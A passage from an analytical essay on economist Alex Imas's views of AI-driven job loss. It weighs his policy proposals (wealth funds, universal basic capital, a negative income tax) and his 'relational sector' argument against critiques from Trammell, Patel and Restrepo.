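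Imas makes the same distinction. He warns that a large part of the population could suffer greatly from losing its main source of income even while GDP rises, and that the growth figures won't show this harm. He also thinks weak demand could hold growth to the lower end of current forecasts without turning it negative. In answering Citrini, he therefore rules out the shrinking economy but not the mass unemployment.

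### Fast losses and slow ones

In the past, farmers who lost their jobs to machines moved to factories, and factory workers moved to services. Imas worries that AI could automate several sectors at nearly the same time, faster than people can find or train for other work. *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, is largely about the possibility that this speed makes AI different from the steam engine.

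He also fears the reverse, the "messy middle" that Molly Kinder has written about, in which AI displaces many people without creating enough wealth to compensate them. If an AI system that costs $190,000 a year replaces an engineer who earns $200,000, the firm saves $10,000, far too little to replace the engineer's income. If the system costs $20,000, the firm saves $180,000 and there is plenty to share. Trammell thinks the first case would be rare and brief, because AI good enough to replace so many people would also make the economy grow fast. Imas agreed that it was hard to imagine AI that could do an engineer's job but stayed only slightly cheaper than the engineer.

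Imas is less worried about whether the money would exist than about whether governments would act. He calls a slow "drip" of job losses one of the worst scenarios. His precedent is telephone operators, whom machines replaced between 1920 and 1940, though the technology was available from the start. The operators found other work, but it paid less and many were underemployed. Their situation never became a national emergency. Imas expects that if unemployment jumped by two or three percentage points, governments would respond quickly, as they did during Covid.

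This undercuts one of his own reasons for optimism. He expects political pressure to produce new social insurance before GDP falls, but that pressure would be weakest if people moved into worse jobs one at a time. The pattern in the payroll data, weak hiring of young people with few layoffs, looks more like the operators' experience than like Citrini's scenario. A forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who doubts AI will do much for productivity, might also be closer to the operators' experience. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), for *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that 10 percent job displacement is likely within the next decade, which is about one percent of jobs a year if spread evenly.

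### Checks, shares and who controls them

Imas's preferred remedy in the essay was a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that would pay dividends to every citizen. He reasoned that if more of the country's income goes to capital, more people should own capital. Citizens could not sell their stakes, because some would otherwise cash out in an emergency or lose their stake to a scam, and would then have neither wages nor capital. He admits this is somewhat paternalistic.

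He also argued that a fund would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies would. He took this position before he worked for Google, so working there can't be the reason for it. But the fund would need money to buy shares, and his examples, Alaska and the United Arab Emirates, used oil money. Trammell suggested in the June interview that a government could raise a broad tax and use it to buy shares for everyone. That would still require a tax, though not one aimed at AI companies.

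Benzell noted that a fund that paid out only at retirement might not prevent a collapse in demand, because it would make people less inclined to spend.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises a more basic challenge. In its model, a firm that automates keeps the savings, but the workers it lays off also stop buying from other firms. Each firm ignores the sales the others lose, so together they automate more than is good even for their own profits. Only a tax on automation fully corrects this. A basic income helps workers but doesn't change firms' incentive to automate, and giving workers equity is a partial fix. If firms do automate too much, Imas's fund would share out the proceeds without solving the problem. This comparison of policies leaves out how hard an automation tax would be to pass and what else it would distort. A government would also have to decide what counts as automation, which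 is difficult when the same software replaces one worker and assists another.

By June, Imas was considering a mixture of policies. He has political objections to a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same regular sum. People can now earn income from their labor, and he argues that if they lose that and depend on a government check for basic needs, whoever is in power has a dangerous hold over them. Patel asked whether the same wasn't true of any redistribution. Imas answered that universal basic capital would give each person their own shares, with the same property rights as any other shareholder. This argument supports private shares better than it supports the fund in his essay, because a citizen who can't sell a stake in a state-run fund still depends on the state to pay the dividend.

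Universal basic capital wouldn't yield much in time to help somebody who loses a job in six months, and the government would have to choose what goes into people's portfolios. Imas thinks the problem of choosing depends on whether AI turns out like electricity or like social media. The benefits of electricity went mostly to the people and firms that used it, so if AI is similar, a fund that holds the whole stock market will capture the gains. With social media, the platforms kept most of the money. If AI follows that pattern, a portfolio without the few winning companies would miss most of the gains, and so would a poorer country that tried to buy a share of them.

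A negative income tax would work sooner. The government pays people whose income is below a certain level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a rate of 50 percent, for example, someone with no income gets $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $10,000, and payments stop at earnings of $30,000. This would help a displaced worker who found a badly paid job or no job, but not an engineer whose pay fell from $200,000 to $60,000. Imas also worries that a later government could abolish it, as it could a basic income.

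He has since put it at the center of his proposals. In the research paper version of *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas assess 24 labor, welfare and tax policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labor. They recommend a phased "least regret" strategy, which should work reasonably well however far automation goes. It is built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. This fits his concern about timing, since a wealth fund takes years to build. The evidence for the ranking is limited because it comes from an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents, not from trials of the policies.

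### What history can settle

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published an essay that called the predicted jobs apocalypse a "complete fantasy". Many economists hold a milder version of this view, that new technology has always destroyed some jobs and created others, and that employment has recovered. But economists are less united on this than they used to be. Guggenheim reported in July that more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures were calling for action on the disruption.

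Imas draws a different lesson from history, using the example of David Ricardo, who wrote during the Industrial Revolution. Ricardo first expected machines to benefit everyone by lowering prices, then decided that they would cause mass unemployment and unrest. He was right that machines would take over the jobs of his day. Yet the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now higher than at any time except around 2000. Ricardo missed that cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on new things, especially services, and that this spending would create work.

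Imas told Patel that he wasn't using the story to predict full employment. Ricardo understood the technology and still got the outcome wrong, and Imas thinks economists today could be just as wrong in either direction. It wasn't obvious in 1820 that the money would go to services, and this time it might go to automated goods. The record also looks worse for individual workers. The economy recovered after telephone operators lost their jobs, but many of the operators never got back to their old pay.

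For this reason he puts little weight on any single economist's forecast, including his own. He cites a survey of economists' predictions by Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh, who found disagreement in every direction and proposed prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices combine their judgments. A market would at least make forecasters commit to predictions that events could prove wrong. But traders can only pool what they know, and, like economists, they don't know the demand elasticities.

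Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to collect data on jobs and their tasks as well as on elasticities. He says that nobody properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing, and that O\*NET, the American government's database of the tasks in each occupation, is outdated and poor. In the meantime, he recommends the demand-collapse essay's method of assuming an outcome, such as a labor share of zero or one that never changes, and working backwards to what would have to cause it. Economists would then know which data to collect first.

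## Why he expects demand for human work to survive

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas also considers a more hopeful outcome. He supposes that machines can make nearly everything people now make, and asks what could still keep people employed.

Imas argues that AI will make commodities cheap, meaning goods whose value doesn't depend on who made them. This raises real incomes, because the same money buys more. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward goods with a high income elasticity, meaning that spending on them grows faster than income. Customers value some of these goods partly because a person provides them, so a firm that automated the person's role would remove some of what customers are paying for. He therefore expects both spending and jobs to move toward these goods.

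Suppose a household spends $80 on commodities, with an income elasticity of 0.75, and $20 on personal services, with an elasticity of 2. If its income rises by 10 percent, it spends $86 on commodities and $24 on services. It spends more on both, but the share going to services rises from 20 to about 22 percent.

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He thinks a doctor is a better example than the ballerinas people tend to picture. Doctors spend much of their time on insurance forms and phone calls. If AI did all of that and worked out the diagnosis too, the doctor would only have to tell the patient and offer support. If patients would pay more to have a person do this, the job would belong to the relational sector, however little of the original work was left.

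He opens the essay with Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafes, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. One company's change of mind about today's machines is weak evidence, but most of his argument is based on how people spend as they get richer.

### What richer people buy

In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Farming became so productive that food took a shrinking share of people's budgets, and workers moved to factories and then to services. Economists call this shift structural change.

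Part of the shift toward services comes from prices. Productivity grows slowly in services, so they become expensive relative to manufactured goods and absorb more of what people spend, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. The rest comes from income, because richer people want different things. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that income effects account for over 75 percent of structural change. With income effects this strong, spending should move toward what richer people want even if AI automates every sector at the same rate. If prices caused most of the shift, his argument would require human services to stay hard to automate.

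The sectors in that research are very broad, though. Services include banking and software as well as nursing, so the estimate shows that richer people want more services, but not that they want a human to provide them.

In the US government's 2022 survey of household spending, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and Imas reports that the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also cites Joachim Hubmer, who found that higher-income households devote a larger share of their spending to labor-intensive goods and services.

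These comparisons are decent evidence of what a poorer family would buy if its income rose and nothing else changed, because rich and poor families were choosing from much the same products. They don't show what either family would buy once AI has created new products. They also don't show whether customers wanted human workers or just had no alternative. A restaurant in 2022 needed cooks and waiters whether or not its customers cared about them, so the figures would look the same if rich people just liked eating out and would be equally happy with a robot kitchen.

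### T-shirts and art prints

Imas cites experiments to show that people care about more than the product itself. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested whether people want a thing more when others want it and can't have it.

In the first study, 118 people from a university pool wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt, out of $15 they had earned. The experimenter then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid more got the shirt at that price, so people had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. Everyone could bid in some sessions, while in others the experimenter first rolled a die in front of the group to exclude some people from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 when some people couldn't.

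Imas cites this doubling, but he and Madarász caution that publicly barring people may have enlarged the effect. In a later study, 100 people bid anonymously online for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Each person bid twice, once supposing that everybody could buy the print and once supposing that only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median bid was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second. Imas writes in the essay that it "nearly doubles", but it rose by half. The closest figure to a doubling in the paper is a rise from $5 to $9 among the 53 percent of participants who bid more when some people were excluded. Another 22 percent bid less.

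The best evidence about the motive comes from a study in which 446 people bid on a print. Some participants knew that the others in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did. They bid 68 cents more, from a base of $3.67, when three of the others might be barred instead of one. Participants who knew that the others wanted it less didn't raise their bids.

None of these studies offered a choice between a person's work and a machine's. Imas and Madarász's examples of exclusivity include limited-edition sneakers, which are made in factories. A company could satisfy the desire for exclusivity by limiting the supply of something robots made.

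Imas tries to close this gap in newer work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on physical art prints that the researchers described as involving more or less AI. Human-made art gained 44 percent in value when only one copy existed instead of many, while AI-generated art gained 21 percent. Imas concludes that people see anything AI helped to make as reproducible, however few copies are said to exist.

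In June he described the result differently, telling Patel that the price of a human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies instead of one, but that for AI art "there's no difference". That conflicts with the 21 percent gain for AI art, unless that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Neither account includes a sample size or a margin of error. In both versions, exclusivity adds more to human art than to AI art, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

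### How far art can stand for nursing

Other researchers have found that people's stated preference for human work is stronger than their spending suggests. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when they thought AI had made it. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson ran an experiment with real incentives, in which 654 people assessed a short story labeled as the work of a human or an AI. The AI label lowered their ratings but did not change how long they read or how much they would pay to finish the story.

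An October experiment, *Creative destruction* (2026), is stronger evidence against Imas's view. People designed games that competed with games designed by AI, and consumers were willing to pay more for the AI games, even when the researchers made it very obvious that no human had been involved. Consumers also knew how much effort had gone into the human games, and knowing this usually raises what people will pay. The study found no evidence that consumers intrinsically prefer human-made products.

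Imas could answer that a game is easy to copy and involves no contact between designer and player, so it is closer to a commodity than to a relational good. But this answer would weaken his own case, because music and film are also easy to copy, and *Someday we will all be artists* counts them among the things people value for the human behind them. He described falling for an album by the band Geese and then obsessively reading about the musicians. His other example was photography, which was followed by Impressionism and a much larger art world, although many portrait painters lost their livelihoods.

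Most of the jobs he is counting on are in care, education, hospitality and similar services, which he says employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure covers whole sectors, so it presumably includes many people who never meet customers.

Art prints are a poor guide to most of this work. Patients don't want a nurse more because other patients have to go without one. They might want another person's attention, which the exclusion experiments don't measure. Teaching is a mixed case. Some parents value a place at a selective school more because it is hard to get, but that does little for teachers at ordinary schools. Imas told Patel that scarcity is only part of the explanation, and that people have an intrinsic preference for empathy and connection. If so, care work may be safer than art, but the evidence would have to come from studies of patients and pupils.

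### The Mongolian economist

Despite his doubts about human workers in an AI economy, Phil Trammell agrees that some goods are what he calls "human-intrinsic", meaning that buyers want a human to provide them. In his Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he thinks that ignoring these goods makes a common argument too quick. The argument is that machines that can do everything, and outnumber us, will collectively earn more than we do, just as the world's non-Italians earn more than its Italians.

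He disagrees with Imas about what happens to all the other goods. In the June interview, he and Patel imagined a Mongolian economist several centuries ago trying to predict the effects of automation. The economist might reason that people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share of their money they spend on singers has stayed negligible.

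In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell wrote that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods ever since the Dark Ages. Society is now hundreds of times richer and commodities are far cheaper, so both of the forces Imas relies on have been operating for centuries. Yet spending on performers is still close to zero as a share of the total. Trammell presumes this is mostly because people kept spending their money on new machine-made goods, and AI should speed up the invention of such goods. For the same reason, he rejects Imas's suggestion that we look at what billionaires buy today. The spending of a rich household in medieval England would have been a bad guide to how much an American on $40,000 a year now spends on human-intrinsic goods.

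Imas replied that performers are the wrong proxy for the relational sector, which as he defines it also includes care, teaching, therapy and hospitality, already a large part of the economy. He also thinks the medieval comparison fails because medieval lords had no automated alternatives, whereas today's billionaires do and still buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. He thinks artisans lost out to factories because most families were too poor to pay extra for a handmade chair once a cheap one would do, and that this could change when commodities cost almost nothing.

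Trammell agreed that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a lot. He didn't accept the point about billionaires, arguing that they may be buying human services only because nobody has yet invented what they would rather have. I think he is right, since no survey of current spending can rule that out. Imas is right that singers are too narrow a test, but his broader category is much harder to measure. Patients pay for drugs, scanners and expertise as well as kindness, and we don't know how much they pay for each.

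The history of computing gives some support to both. Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even as the number of transistors grew enormously, so machines can multiply without taking up most of people's spending. But Patel noted that an H100, a chip used for AI, cost more to rent in June than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. People had found new uses for computing power, which fits Trammell's point about new goods.

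### A smaller share of a larger economy

Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall, and argues only that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies.

Suppose relational goods grow to half of all spending, but machines do most of the work behind them, so that workers get 40 percent of the money spent on these goods and 5 percent of the rest. The labor share would be 22.5 percent, compared with about 60 percent today. Many people could still have jobs, but output would have to grow to about 2.7 times its current level for workers as a group to earn what they earn now.

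A reader commented that the essay assumes the gains from AI will reach most of the population. If they don't, the relational sector would depend on a small number of owners as customers, and they have time for only so many therapy sessions and meals. Imas acknowledges that time somewhat limits this demand, but he expects the owners' taste for exclusive things to keep them spending. They could do that without spreading the money widely, so his case depends more on redistribution than the essay suggests.

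### People who never have enough

Trammell and Patel also doubt that the richest people will spend most of their money on human work. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta stock, where it pays for more data centers.

Trammell compared a person who eventually has enough of what machines can provide with one who always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe. The second person saves more. If the two start out equally rich, and the first person's fortune grows by 2 percent a year and the second's by 5 percent, the second owns about 95 percent of their combined wealth after a century. That person's wants then largely determine what the economy produces. In the past, even a tycoon who only wanted to build had to pay workers, but Patel pointed out that robots could do the building in future.

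Imas answered that tycoons have mostly wanted other people's admiration and ended up building libraries. He also expects the return on investment to fall once people have had enough of what machines make, which would encourage the rich to spend. Trammell thought that great fortunes had broken up mainly because their owners died and left them to heirs who squandered them or to foundations that spent them. Longer lives or better-run trusts might keep fortunes intact. When Patel suggested that a few exceptional people could dominate the economy, Imas said he had "nothing to say about that". His argument is about typical preferences, so it doesn't cover a world in which a handful of unusual people own most things.

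### Restrepo's limit

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, takes the pessimistic view of the labor share to its limit in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without bound.

He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which doesn't. AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but nobody will pay them more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. This puts a ceiling on labor's share of income:

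labor share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the computing power it would take to reproduce everyone's work. It stays roughly fixed while machine compute grows, so the ceiling falls toward zero. In this model, average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop rising with the economy.

The limit may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and uses 10^15 to 10^18 for each human brain. Eight billion people would then have at least 8,000 times the computing power of today's machines, which keeps the ceiling above 99.9 percent. Machine compute would have to grow several thousandfold before the ceiling fell far enough to matter. Brain speed is only a rough proxy for the computing power needed to replace someone's work, so these figures illustrate scale and can't be used to predict when the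 change will come.

Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for the absence of a human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it wasn't human. Surely few would, but Imas's example of the doctor doesn't depend on parents refusing the AI, since it could make the diagnosis and a person could explain it.

Imas and Restrepo disagree about whether a finite amount of computing power can replace a person in every job. If some customers insist on a person however good the machine is, no amount of computing power can replace that person, and Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply to the job. If those customers also spend more on such services in step with their incomes, the labor share need not fall to zero. Restrepo assumes that no such jobs exist, so his result can't show that Imas is wrong about what people want.

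### What Imas concedes

People's wants may also change. Imas told Patel he often hears that people just aren't used to AI yet, and that they will one day consider an AI therapist the better product. He tentatively replied that people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children, so evolution should preserve the preference, though he said he wasn't making a prediction. Natural selection takes many generations, so it would do little to protect the jobs of therapists starting work today.

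He also concedes that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. To find out, researchers would have to offer people versions of the same service at different prices, with a human doing all of the work, one task or none, and work out how much extra people would pay for the human. He accepts that his argument fails if the preference for humans is weak or covers too few jobs. Even good data would not resolve Trammell's objection, because people can't say how much they would spend on products that don't exist.

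The argument works best for rich countries, where people can spend their rising incomes on more human services. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making commodities for richer ones. If AI lets rich countries make those goods at home, the exporters lose their customers before their own people can afford to spend much on one another's services. Care and teaching are harder to export than shirts because much of their value comes from being in the same room.

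Imas can also imagine a better outcome, in which AI spreads quickly and gives countries such as Nigeria capabilities they never had. Mobile banking is already more common in Nigeria than in Germany. He doesn't put probabilities on either outcome, and he faults himself and other economists for paying the question too little attention. Trammell recommends that these countries invest in the AI economy now, because even small savings could buy a great deal if machine-made goods become very cheap. But the countries most at risk also have the least money to invest.
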